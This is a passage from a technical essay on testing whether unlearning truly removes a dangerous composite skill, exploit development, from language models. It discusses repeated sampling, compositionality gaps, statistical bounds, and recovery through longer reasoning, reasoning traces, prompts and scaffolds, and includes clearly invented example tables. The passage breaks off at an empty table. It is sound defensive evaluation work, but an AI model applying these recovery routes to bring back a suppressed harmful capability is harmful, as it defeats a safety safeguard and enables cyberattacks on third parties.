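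Real test sets are somewhere in between. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that a coding model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250. If every bug had been equally hard, 27 attempts would have been enough to fix 99%. A much weaker model, Gemma-2B, went from solving 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000, where equal difficulty would have given about 86%. Repetition brings out a weak skill, but no realistic number of attempts creates a missing one. No model in the older Pythia family solved any of the same programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

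*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the chance of still failing any one task shrinks exponentially with more attempts, while the average over a set that includes many very hard tasks improves far more slowly. This makes it risky to extrapolate from a handful of runs, and *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* (2025) finds that the standard methods are unreliable with few samples. Agents show the same pattern. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian in which the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

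Repeated attempts have already changed the picture for unlearned facts. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, drew 200 answers from each model to every question about the TOFU authors it was supposed to have forgotten. They then estimated how often at least one answer in a batch would be right, as judged by a separate model. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | One answer | 128 answers |
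|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8 | 88.6 |
| Retrained without the forgotten authors | 16.9 | 62.2 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 20.6 | 74.5 |
| Unlearned with LoUK | 4.9 | 60.2 |
| Unlearned with RULE-GradDiff, their own method | 0.1 | 4.1 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues interpret the rising scores as leakage and conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget. But the retrained model in the second row never saw these authors, so its 62.2% must come from lucky guesses or a lenient judge, and much of the rise in the other rows probably does too. The NPO model scores 12 points higher than the retrained model at 128 answers, which suggests leftover knowledge. LoUK looks much better than the retrained model when each gives one answer, but about the same when each gives 128. The reference model therefore needs as many attempts as the changed one, or the evaluator will mistake luck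 for a surviving skill.

### Who recognises the success?

One correct attempt among 200 doesn't help a person who can't tell which one it is. Brown and colleagues gave school competition problems to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. But when a majority vote or a scoring model had to choose the answer, accuracy rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% at best. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) treats the share with at least one correct answer as out of reach unless something can certify a correct answer, and notes that few fields have such a check.

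Exploit development is one of the exceptions, since running an exploit usually shows whether it works. The intermediate steps can be harder to check. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) shows that a check on finished work need not help anyone choose between half-finished candidates. In the 20-step example with p = 0.80, a user who can check only the end result needs about 87 full attempts on average (1/0.0115). A user who can check every step, and repeat it until it is right, needs an average of 1.25 tries per step, or 25 single-step tries in all. A success rate of about 1% is therefore much more dangerous when the user is an expert who can spot a wrong step than when the user is a novice who can judge only the result.

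### Right parts, wrong whole

So far the composite task has failed because some step failed. A model can also do every part correctly and still get the whole wrong. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, trace the name for this, the compositionality gap, to Press and colleagues (2022), who tested GPT-3 models on questions that join two facts. The gap is

(tasks with every part right but the whole wrong) / (tasks with every part right)

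*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-1.7B on 20 chains of facts, such as one from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. The model answered both single questions correctly for all 20 chains but only 12 of the combined questions, so its gap was 8/20, or 40%. When the combined questions were worded differently, it answered 14 correctly, and the gap fell to 30%. Models often gave the intermediate answer instead of the final one, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country.

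An evaluator comparing the gap before and after unlearning should use only the tasks on which both versions of the model get every part right. Otherwise, if unlearning makes the model fail parts of the hardest tasks, those tasks drop out of the calculation, and the gap may shrink even though the model has become worse. The evaluator also needs to test several wordings, because one rewording moved Qwen's gap by ten points.

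Losing the ability to combine skills would leave the scores on the separate parts unchanged but lower the score on the composite task. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) uses a method that helps to distinguish this from weaker parts. It links pairs of school mathematics problems so that the second needs the answer to the first, and compares the score on the pairs with the product of the two separate scores, S₁ × S₂. For example, a model might solve 90% of each kind of problem and 81% of the pairs. If unlearning lowers the separate scores to 80% and the pair score to 64%, the weaker parts explain the whole loss. If the separate scores stay at 90% and the pair score falls to 30%, the separate scores can't explain the loss. Correlation between failures on the two parts couldn't explain it either, because if the model fails each part 10% of the time, at most 20% of the pairs can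 contain a failure. The remaining explanation is that the model fails within pairs at problems it can solve separately.

Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. On four kinds of two-step problem, Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, with no improvement between 70 and 405 billion parameters. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, which reasons before answering. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested models without any written reasoning on questions that combine facts models generally know. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4.

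This kind of gap can arise without unlearning. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on artificial facts, which the models learned almost perfectly. The models could combine a new pair of facts only if training had included chains that used the second fact as a second step. Otherwise they stayed near chance however long they trained. The earlier layers identified the middle item correctly, but the later layers had only learned to read out finished answers. A reference model that has never seen an exploit may have a wide gap for the same reason, so the evaluator has to measure the reference model's gap too.

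The original model's gap between component and composite performance may be misleadingly narrow. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" just because her name and the country's often appear together, so they excluded questions whose subject and answer could have appeared together in training. Memorised exploits can narrow the gap in the same way, so erasing them would widen it on familiar tasks.

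### What 0 out of 40 proves

If a changed model solves none of 40 tasks, its true success rate could still be above zero. Suppose every trial is independent and has the same probability q of success. The chance of no successes is (1 − q)⁴⁰. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − q)⁴⁰ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072

The true success rate could therefore still be as high as about 7.2%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a shortcut for surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication: divide three by the number of cases. Here that gives 3/40, or 7.5%. The error bars in most papers would be misleading here, because the usual formula, ±1.96√(s(1 − s)/n), gives a margin of zero when the score s is zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against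 using that formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

A bound of 7.2% gives little assurance. The model from the start of this section, with its 1.2% success rate, would score 0 out of 40 about 63% of the time, yet it would probably succeed at least once in 200 attempts. To rule out a rate of 1.2%, an evaluator would need about 260 trials without a success. To show that 200 attempts have at most a 5% chance of producing a success, the evaluator would need nearly 12,000 such trials.

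Even the 7.2% depends on conditions that a set of exploit tasks doesn't meet. According to O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business*, the trials must be independent and have a constant probability of success. Unequal difficulty matters little by itself. When the probabilities differ, the chance of no successes is at most what it would be if every task had the average probability, so the bound still holds for the average over those 40 tasks. But applying it to exploit development in general would require 40 random draws from all the tasks the skill covers, and no list of those tasks exists. Competition organisers choose tasks that make good puzzles, and evaluators then choose the ones that are easy to run and score. A model might fail all 40 and still succeed often against old, badly maintained software, which nobody would set as a challenge. Repeating the tasks doesn't fix this. Ten attempts at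 each would give 400 runs but still cover only 40 tasks, so dividing three by 400 would give an upper bound that is far too low.

When successes are too rare to count, an evaluator can estimate the success rate for each subtask and multiply the results. Højmark et al. (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, found that this method underestimates the true rate on many realistic tasks. Such an underestimate is dangerous when testing for removal because it can make a skill seem gone when the model still has it.

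Other evidence can narrow the range. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that analysts should combine a zero with whatever else they know, and should be candid rather than conservative. For instance, an evaluator has good reason to expect a rate above zero if the unlearning method leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The reference model's results on the same tasks are also informative.

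### An invented evaluation

All the figures in this table are made up. The 40 exploit tasks are new. Each is divided into subtasks, as in Cybench, and the model attempts each subtask with the answers to the earlier ones supplied. The component tests have 1,000 tasks each. The fourth row, a control for task length, is a set of harmless programming projects with about as many steps as the exploits.

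| Invented data | Original | Changed | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit tasks solved in one attempt (of 40) | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| Exploit tasks solved within 200 attempts (of 40) | 31 | 17 | 4 |
| Exploit tasks with every subtask solved (of 40) | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Harmless long projects finished in one attempt (of 40) | 16 | 12 | 16 |
| Writing code (%) | 82 | 81 | 82 |
| Debugging (%) | 78 | 69 | 77 |

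The second row rules out removal for a budget of 200 attempts. The changed model solves 17 tasks, while the reference model, which never learned the skill, solves four, and that difference is far too large to be luck. The first row alone would have suggested removal, because there the changed model does no better than the reference model. If the changed model had also solved about four tasks in the second row, the composite half of the claim would have held up to 200 attempts.

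The changed model has some general damage, but too little to explain the result. It still finishes 12 of the harmless projects, compared with 16 before, and those projects are as long as the exploits. If general damage were the main cause, that number would have fallen much further. The debugging score can't settle the question by itself. It fell by nine points, three times the margin, and a loss that large at every step of a 20-step exploit, from 0.95 to 0.86, would cut the success rate from 36% to about 5%. The model would then score 0 out of 40 about 13% of the time.

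Suppression fits these results best. The changed model solves every subtask on 15 exploit tasks, three times as many as the reference model. Suppose the original model also solved every subtask on those 15 and completed 11 of them. The compositionality gap on those tasks would then have risen from 27% (4/15) to 100%. The changed model solved 17 tasks when given more attempts, so it can still combine the parts, though rarely. Without that result, the larger gap would look like a loss of that ability. The failed runs might reveal why it rarely succeeds, for example if it often stops before the final step or describes an attack without running it.

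Both parts of the developer's claim are wrong, because the skill comes back with repetition and debugging has gotten worse. An evaluator who collected only the first and fifth rows, which take the fewest resources to collect, would have reported a clean removal.

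## Can the model reason its way back to the skill?

A model that fails a task when it has to answer quickly may succeed if it can think for longer. If it kept the component abilities, it might use them to rebuild the removed skill. This is called recomposition. Facts are the best place to start, because logic determines which facts follow from others. For example, a model that has forgotten that A implies C can still derive it if it remembers that A implies B and that B implies C.

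### Facts that follow from other facts

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, turned this observation into a definition. They write a fact as two things and the relation between them, such as (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross), and they link facts by rules such as

(X, husband, Z) ∧ (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

This means that if Z is X's husband and Y's father, then Y is X's child. (The rule ignores stepchildren.) Let K be the facts the model knew, U the facts that unlearning removed, and R the rules. The deductive closure Ω(K∖U, R) contains the remaining facts and everything that follows from them by any number of steps. A method deeply unlearns a fact k if

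k ∉ Ω(K∖U, R)

If the model has lost k but k still follows from what it knows, the unlearning is superficial.

Their test set, EDU-RELAT, has 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules. They taught these facts to four models of between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters, then used four methods to make each model forget a single family fact, repeating this for 55 facts. Making one fact underivable could mean removing more than ten. There are usually several sets of facts whose removal would be just enough, so they scored each method against the set U* that it came closest to removing:

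recall = |U ∩ U*| / |U*|

Accuracy is the share of all the facts outside U* that the model still knew.

Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone with little other damage. But no method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy on any model. The best result was an accuracy of 0.77 with recall of at least 0.8, from gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B, so forgetting one fact properly also removed nearly a quarter of the others. The damage was greatest close to the target. On the two Llama models, gradient ascent at that level of recall preserved more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships.

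Even a recall of 0.8 is a lenient standard, because the target still follows from the remaining facts whenever recall is below 1. The score measures only a method's progress toward removing the target.

Wu and colleagues also use a program to deduce what follows from the single facts the model gives, so they don't test whether the model can combine those facts itself. Models often answer each step of a question correctly but still get the combined question wrong, a failure known as the compositionality gap. Deep unlearning is therefore a stricter standard than a developer needs if the concern is the model's own reasoning, but it is the right standard if the concern is a person who asks for the premises and does the logic.

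### Asking by a roundabout route

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, made the model do the reasoning. If a model should forget that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, they ask which continent his country of citizenship is in, without mentioning France. This question is a chain, the form that earlier benchmarks mostly used. In their other five forms, the model must apply a general rule to a case, carry a property over from one name for a thing to another, find what satisfies two conditions, eliminate all the alternatives but one, or reason backwards from a false consequence (if A implies B and B is false, A is false).

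For each form they calculate

forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning) / (accuracy before)

These are some of the scores for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent. The task vector method trains a copy of the model on the unwanted material, then subtracts the resulting parameter changes from the original model.

| Method | Direct question | Chain | Elimination | Backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
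| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
| Task vector | 59.0 | 63.5 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 10.6 |

An evaluator who tested the task vector method only with direct questions and chains would have missed most of what the model could still work out. But methods fail on different kinds of questions. Gradient ascent worked better against chains than against direct questions, so indirect questions don't always get more out of a model. The elimination scores may also be too high as a measure of what the model remembers, because a question that rules out the alternatives gives away part of its answer. A model that never knew the fact would probably get some of these questions right.

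Qian and colleagues then tried to recover the forgotten answers in three ways: sampling the model's answers instead of always taking the most likely words, storing its parameters less precisely, and repeating key words from the question. They measured the recovery rate, which is the share of successfully forgotten questions that the model then gets right. Across three models, six unlearning methods and the three recovery methods, the rate was higher for multi-step questions than for direct ones in 40 of 54 comparisons. Qian and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly blocks direct retrieval and leaves the connections between facts intact. That may be right, but lucky guesses could explain some of the difference. There are far fewer continents than countries, so a guess is more likely to be right when the indirect question asks for a continent and the direct one asks for a country. Comparing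 each model with one that never learned the facts would have shown how much guessing contributes, but they compared it with its original instead.

One method, PALU, resisted recovery very well on Llama. The model recovered no more than 12.9% of the forgotten answers under any of the three treatments, but its score on a general reasoning test fell to about half of the original's. A model that reasons badly is unlikely to reconstruct a removed skill, so an evaluator shouldn't credit a method with preventing recomposition until the model has passed a retain test for reasoning.

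### Cutting the paths to a fact

If a model can infer a deleted fact from other facts, a developer can delete some of those too. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, try to delete as few as possible. In their example, the model should forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. It could infer this from knowing that Arthur is Ron's father and Ginny's father, or that Molly is Ron's mother and Ginny's mother. Deleting one fact about Arthur and one about Molly prevents both inferences, so there is no need to delete all four.

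Their method, DUMIC, first searches for supporting paths by asking the model about related people and by reading further names from its internal activations. Another model discards paths that don't really support the target. DUMIC then chooses the set of facts C that breaks every remaining path at the lowest total cost:

minimise Σ c(t) over the facts t in C, where C contains at least one fact from every path

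The cost c(t) is the model's confidence in the fact, so the method prefers to delete facts that the model holds less firmly.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 Harry Potter facts for each of two large models. The results below are for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 after unlearning with NPO plus ordinary training on retained text. A path scores 1 if the model now gets any fact in the path wrong. Otherwise, the score is the fractional drop in the model's confidence in the path's weakest fact. The second column gives the share of nearby facts on which the model's answer was unchanged.

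| Facts removed | Supporting paths weakened | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.778 |
| Target and all known supports | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.662 |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.744 |

Removing every support destroyed most of the neighbouring knowledge. The minimum cut avoided most of this damage but weakened the paths much less. The trade-off was better on Qwen3.5-27B, where the minimum cut scored 0.883 on paths and 0.891 on nearby answers.

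These scores overstate the method's success in two ways. First, they average over paths, but one intact path is enough to rebuild a fact. A target with nine of its ten paths broken would score 0.9 and still be derivable. Second, the count of nearby facts excludes the supports, which the method deletes on purpose. Success also depends on finding the paths. The search on Gemma found 1,376 valid paths, while a separate map of the books' characters yielded 2,794. When the number of targets on Qwen rose from 50 to 200, the average path score fell from 0.99 to 0.73.

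This strategy removes things that the target skill depends on. For a composite skill, the recombination argument applies, because the developer has promised to keep the component abilities. The strategy can work only if the skill also depends on something that customers don't need. Knowing which flaws are worth pursuing might be an example, though security staff need that knowledge too.

### From facts to procedures

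All the results so far concern facts, and Qian and colleagues state that their benchmark covers only explicit factual knowledge, so applying these results to skills is an inference. EDU-RELAT comes with a full list of one-step rules. Nobody has such a list leading from programming to exploit development, so the deductive closure is undefined for that skill. A model also has to find a workable procedure among many bad ones and carry it out without a serious mistake, which could make recomposition harder for skills than for facts. But a model can test its guesses about a program by running it.

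Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposed a test that applies to procedures and is meant to show whether language models can discover things or only recall them. The evaluator picks a known result T, such as a theorem or an algorithm, and removes its "forget-closure" from the model: every statement and paraphrase of T, the intermediate results that lead to it, and the indirect routes to it. The model then has to derive T again using basic axioms and tools. A proof assistant (a program that checks each step of a proof) or a set of hidden tests determines whether it has succeeded.

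This position paper reports no experiments. Its hardest problem is deciding where the forget-closure ends. Even the axioms together imply the theorem T, so somebody has to decide which building blocks are basic enough to keep. That choice is easier for an evaluator of composite skills, because the developer has promised to keep the component abilities. Rebuilding T would be an achievement for Yang, but for the developer it would mean that the removal had failed.

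Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a trial of this kind in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* It was not large-scale, covering 20 algorithms and three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. They unlearned each algorithm by rewarding the model for readable answers that revealed nothing about the algorithm. They didn't try to remove everything that leads to it, which makes the trial less strict than Yang's but closer to the case of a composite skill, where the component abilities remain.

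The model then received a programming problem that needed the algorithm, such as inventing a way to find shortest routes within a given number of steps. It could run code, and when a solution failed, a second copy of the same unlearned model commented on the error. A solution counted only if it passed all the tests within a time limit matched to the real algorithm's speed. Each model made 128 attempts per algorithm, spread over eight versions of the problem. These are some of the success rates without hints, in percent:

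| Algorithm | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane (largest sum of neighbouring numbers) | 96.1 | 82.8 | 98.4 |
| Dijkstra (shortest routes) | 55.5 | 8.6 | 88.3 |
| Euclid (greatest common divisor) | 37.5 | 1.6 | 37.5 |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt (finding a word in a text) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strassen (fast matrix multiplication) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all 20 | 30.1 | 6.6 | 35.2 |

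Of the 20 algorithms, 11 were recovered by at least one model, and all 11 were among the 12 with low difficulty ratings on a programming site. No model recovered any of the six with the highest ratings. All 384 attempts at Knuth–Morris–Pratt, the algorithm Yang had suggested for a first trial, failed.

The successes don't prove that the models reinvented the algorithms. A judge found traces of the algorithm in 4% to 10% of the unlearned models' answers to direct questions, depending on the model, so some knowledge remained and may have helped. There is no reference model for measuring how much it helped, because training one that had never seen these algorithms would have been too expensive.

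The failures are ambiguous too, because a model can lose its usual way of retrieving an algorithm while still having the algorithm in its parameters. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues stopped models that had unlearned nothing from writing the algorithm's name, and this alone cut the success rate by 19–39%. Step-by-step hints raised the success rate of the two thinking models that had undergone unlearning above 70%, so most of the failures can't have come from an inability to write the code.

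I think these results make recomposition plausible but not certain for exploit development. Small models rebuilt some textbook procedures with a short core idea, but failed at those that need a less obvious one. The core ideas behind exploits probably vary in the same way.

### Giving the model more room to think

An evaluator can look for recomposition by changing only how long the model may reason. The test would go like this:

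- Take new exploit tasks and three models: the original, the changed one and the reference.
- Give each model a reasoning allowance of, say, 1,000 tokens (word fragments), then 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000. Keep the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts the same throughout.
- Plot each model's success rate against the allowance and compare the three curves.

| Curve of the changed model | Likely meaning |
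|---|---|
| Flat, and level with the reference | The model doesn't rebuild the skill within the longest allowance. This supports removal up to that length. |
| Rising towards the original while the reference stays flat | Reasoning reaches something that the reference model never had, so at least part of the skill was suppressed rather than removed. |
| Rising in parallel with the reference, at the same height | Both models build the skill from its components. Removal holds by comparison, but the changed model may still be dangerous. |
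| Parallel to the original, but lower | Reasoning helps as much as it did before, and unlearning has cost a roughly fixed amount. Component tests can show whether this is general damage. If the curve is also above the reference's, the skill has not been removed. |

The earlier example of computing 23 × 14 by repeated addition illustrates the third row. An unlearned model that multiplies this way has no more of the skill than the reference model. No unlearning method can prevent this workaround without damaging the model's ability to add or plan.

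A flat curve could also mean that the model didn't use all the tokens it was allowed. Zhao and colleagues found that after several failures, their models wrote less and less and then stopped attempting the problem, which they call "thought collapse". The evaluator should therefore record how many tokens each model used. The test should also include some harmless problems that need long reasoning, because a model with damaged reasoning will have a flat curve on everything.

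The curve may also rise because a long stretch of reasoning can contain many separate guesses. To check this, the evaluator can compare one run of 64,000 tokens with 16 runs of 4,000, counting the set of short runs as a success if any of them succeeds. If the short runs do as well, the extra length only adds more guesses. If the single long run does better, the model is probably building on its earlier steps.

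Zhao and colleagues' results give a rough idea of what such curves might look like. The Thinking version of Qwen3-4B, which reasons at length, recovered far more than the Instruct version. But the two versions differ in training, and the Instruct version may have been worse at these tasks before unlearning. In a test on the Thinking version, feedback from the second copy kept the model working for more rounds and raised its success rate, but the model recovered no additional algorithms. More reasoning may therefore help a model complete ideas it can already reach, but not come up with missing ones.

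### Drawing many answers

Instead of one long attempt, an evaluator can ask for many. The earlier TOFU results from Reisizadeh and colleagues use a measure called leak@k, the expected score of the most revealing answer among k. When each answer either leaks the fact or doesn't, they estimate it for a question by drawing n answers, counting the c that leak, and calculating

leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

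where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of k answers contains no leak. Using all 200 answers in this way gives a steadier estimate than drawing k answers once and taking the worst.

They also summarise the whole curve by fitting

leak@k = 1 − (1 − leak@1) · k^(−γ)

in which a smaller γ means slower leakage. The model retrained without the forgotten authors has a γ of 0.155, while NPO has 0.223 and LoUK 0.141. By this number, LoUK leaks more slowly than a model that never saw the authors. But between 64 and 128 answers, LoUK's leakage rises by 12.2 points and the retrained model's by only 5.7. The fitted number hides this, so it is better to compare the curves themselves.

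The sampling settings matter as much as the number of answers. The top-p setting limits the model to the most likely next words whose probabilities add up to p. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that leakage on TOFU rose steeply as they drew more answers with p at 1, but hardly rose with p at 0.2 because the answers were nearly all alike. An evaluator who draws 128 answers at the lower setting therefore learns little more than they would from one.

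The retrained model's high scores are not due to luck alone. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) also finds that a model trained without TOFU's forget-set authors often answers questions about them correctly, and suggests that it infers the answers from similar authors in its training data. This resembles recomposition, except that the model works from patterns instead of premises.

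Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, make the appropriate comparison, which is with a retrained model. They train two small models, one with the unwanted material and one without it, and use the difference between their predictions to steer a large model. They then train the large model to imitate its steered version. They report that the result matches the retrained model on leak@k over TOFU. However, TOFU consists of biographical facts, so this doesn't show that the method would also remove a procedure.

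### Reading the model's reasoning

Many newer models write out a reasoning trace before the final answer, and anyone who can read the trace may find information that the answer leaves out. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) used RMU on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model and had another model judge its traces on WMDP questions. The trace still revealed sensitive information in 19.7% of cases.

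*ShadowBench* (2026) found a similar pattern when it made a model unlearn Elon Musk. The overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones collapsed almost at once, but the model kept naming him in its reasoning until it was close to breaking down. To test whether the name mattered, the study took 50 questions that a reasoning model had answered correctly and told the model not to mention the person's name while thinking. Accuracy fell from 100% to 63%. Some of this drop may be chance, because a rerun of questions selected this way might also have scored below 100% without that instruction. But the drop is consistent with what happened when Zhao and colleagues blocked the names of algorithms.

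A trace can contain forgotten material because the model either recalled it or worked it out. *REDaCT* (2026) counts both as failures, defining the goal for reasoning models as preventing information from being "revealed or indirectly reconstructed". *CiPO* (2026) also combines them in its leak score, for which a judge rates from 0 to 1 how far the trace retains, reconstructs or hints at the forgotten knowledge. Combining them is sensible when any leak is unacceptable, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the model rebuilt a skill has to separate them, for example by checking whether the procedure appears at once or only after steps that lead to it. The reference model's traces on the same tasks can help, since that model has nothing to recall.

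When a model reveals unlearned information in its reasoning trace but not in its final answer, this is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it looks. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, taught a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model about 60 invented authors, each with a distinctive phrase. They trained it to restate the author's biography in its reasoning, then applied NPO to the final answers only. When they supplied the first six tokens of each phrase, the complete phrase appeared in 83% of the traces and 60% of the answers. This gap is consistent with the parameters still holding facts that the answers concealed.

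Li, Fan and Zhuang then replaced the model's reasoning with a short neutral sentence, leaving the parameters unchanged. The share of answers containing the forgotten phrase fell to 37%, but when they repeated the experiment with a different random seed, the replacement raised it to 100%. On another model the gap was strongly negative because the model had stopped marking where its reasoning ended, so the scoring program counted the reasoning as part of the answer. The gap therefore doesn't establish whether knowledge remains in the parameters. They recommend routinely replacing the reasoning in this way and measuring how much probability the model gives to each token of the forgotten phrase. Their experiment, like most on reasoning traces, concerns memorised facts. When the skill is a procedure, an evaluator can also carry out the steps in the trace to see whether they work.

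## Can tools, scaffolding or supplied information restore the skill?

When a model reasons its way back to a skill, it uses only what it already knows. A user can also give the model what it lacks, in the prompt or through the scaffold. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that unlearning can therefore never guarantee that a model is unable to do something.

### The argument from learning in the prompt

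Language models can pick up a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. Shumailov and colleagues define "ununlearning" as using it to teach a model "previously removed or never learned knowledge". Write M for the original model, M̂ for the unlearned one and X̂ for the removed material. Ununlearning succeeds if somebody can find a prompt for which

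M̂(prompt + X̂) ≈ M(X̂)

so that the unlearned model responds much as the original did.

In one example, a developer wants a model that can't reason about tigers. The model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. The developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger but keeps "cat", "big" and "striped", because the model needs them for other animals. A user then describes a big striped cat in the prompt, and the model can reason about tigers again.

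Retraining from scratch doesn't solve this, because a model that had never read about tigers would still understand the same prompt. Under the strict definition of unlearning, no method can do better than that model. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter requests and answers. They expect the filters to be imperfect too, partly because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context.

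Shumailov and colleagues report no experiment, but their argument shows that even exact unlearning guarantees nothing if a user can define the removed knowledge using knowledge the model kept. Whether a user could do this for a composite skill depends largely on how long the definition would be. A tiger can be defined in one line, but exploit development might take a textbook, and some of the skill may be judgement that nobody has written down. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that models can't perfectly solve some tasks from descriptions alone. Their argument also relies on the user to supply the definition, whereas in the recombination argument of Barez and colleagues the model fits the pieces together by itself.

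### Supplying the facts

A model that has only lost a fact should be able to use it again when the prompt supplies it. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* by asking unlearned models about TOFU's invented authors, with and without the forgotten answer in the prompt. All six unlearning methods made the models worse at using the supplied answer. Compared with the original models, scores fell by 15.5% to 100% on Gemma-2B-IT and by 13.4% to 100% on Qwen3-8B. Under RMU, both models scored below 0.05 out of 1, and Gemma responded to one question by repeating "den" even though the prompt contained the answer.

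Shumailov and colleagues expected imperfect unlearning to make the problem worse. Here it made the models harder to re-teach through the prompt, but only because RMU damaged their ability to read certain text. A model never trained on text about these authors would presumably have repeated the answer from the prompt, which the RMU models could not do.

The damage is avoidable. Peng and colleagues added a third term to the usual two, so that training minimises

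−λ_f L_f + λ_r L_r + λ_c C

where L_f is the model's error on the forgotten material, L_r is its error on the retained material, and C measures how far its answers differ from the original model's when the prompt contains the forgotten fact. The λs are weights. With this term, RMU's scores on supplied facts rose to 0.99 on Gemma and 0.97 on Qwen. Across the three methods they modified, scores on direct questions changed by only two or three points on average, as rated by another model. Two unlearned models can therefore look alike on an ordinary forget test and respond in opposite ways once a user supplies the missing fact.

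Examples in the prompt don't always help. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that five examples from the forget set failed to restore an unlearned Yi-6B, whose score had fallen from 78.9 to zero. If those examples didn't include the answers under test, the result is weak evidence about whether the model could use a supplied fact. The zero score may also mean that the model was too damaged to answer.

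A prompt can also bring back knowledge without supplying it. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) recovered about twice as many forgotten answers by emphasising key words in the prompt as by sampling the model's answers. Emphasis adds no facts, so the recovered answers probably came from the model's own parameters.

### Five kinds of help

Scaffolds like those for capture-the-flag tasks can provide much more than facts. Suppose a model has lost multiplication and has to work out 23 × 14. A scaffold could help in these ways:

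| Help | Example | What success shows about the model | What the scaffold contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | The times tables | It can apply facts that it reads | The facts |
| A plan | "Find 23 × 4 and 23 × 10, then add them" | It can carry out the steps | The way to split the task |
| A tool | A calculator | It can call the tool and copy the result | The multiplication itself |
| Memory | Saved working from an earlier problem | It can follow or adapt an example | Whatever the saved working contains |
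| Checks and retries | A program that rejects every answer except 322 | It sometimes produces the right answer | The choice of which answer to keep |

In every row, the system as a whole can now multiply, which may be all that matters to someone worried about what users can do with it. The rows differ in how much of the work the model did. Success with a calculator is almost no evidence that the model can multiply. Success with a checker is much better evidence, because the model still has to produce the answer and the checker only shows whether it is right.

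If a supplied plan splits the task into ordinary programming and debugging, a model that kept its component abilities should succeed with it, and success supports the developer's claim that those abilities remain. If a step requires something specific to exploits, success suggests that the model kept more than its component abilities. Evaluators may find it hard to tell these cases apart by reading the plan.

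### Running the reference model in the same scaffold

A more reliable way to tell them apart is to give the reference model exactly the same help, as in the earlier example of the French dictionary. For a composite task C, an elicitation budget B and some added help h, the evaluator calculates

leftover(h) = S(changed model, C, B + h) − S(reference model, C, B + h)

If both models succeed, the scaffold and the models' general abilities are enough to produce the skill, so the result is no sign that any of it survived unlearning. If only the changed model succeeds, it has kept something that the reference model never had. If only the reference model succeeds, unlearning has damaged the changed model's ability to use the help, as RMU did in the experiment on invented authors.

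The numbers below are invented. They show how many of 100 new exploit tasks each model solves in one attempt.

| Invented data | Original | Changed | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
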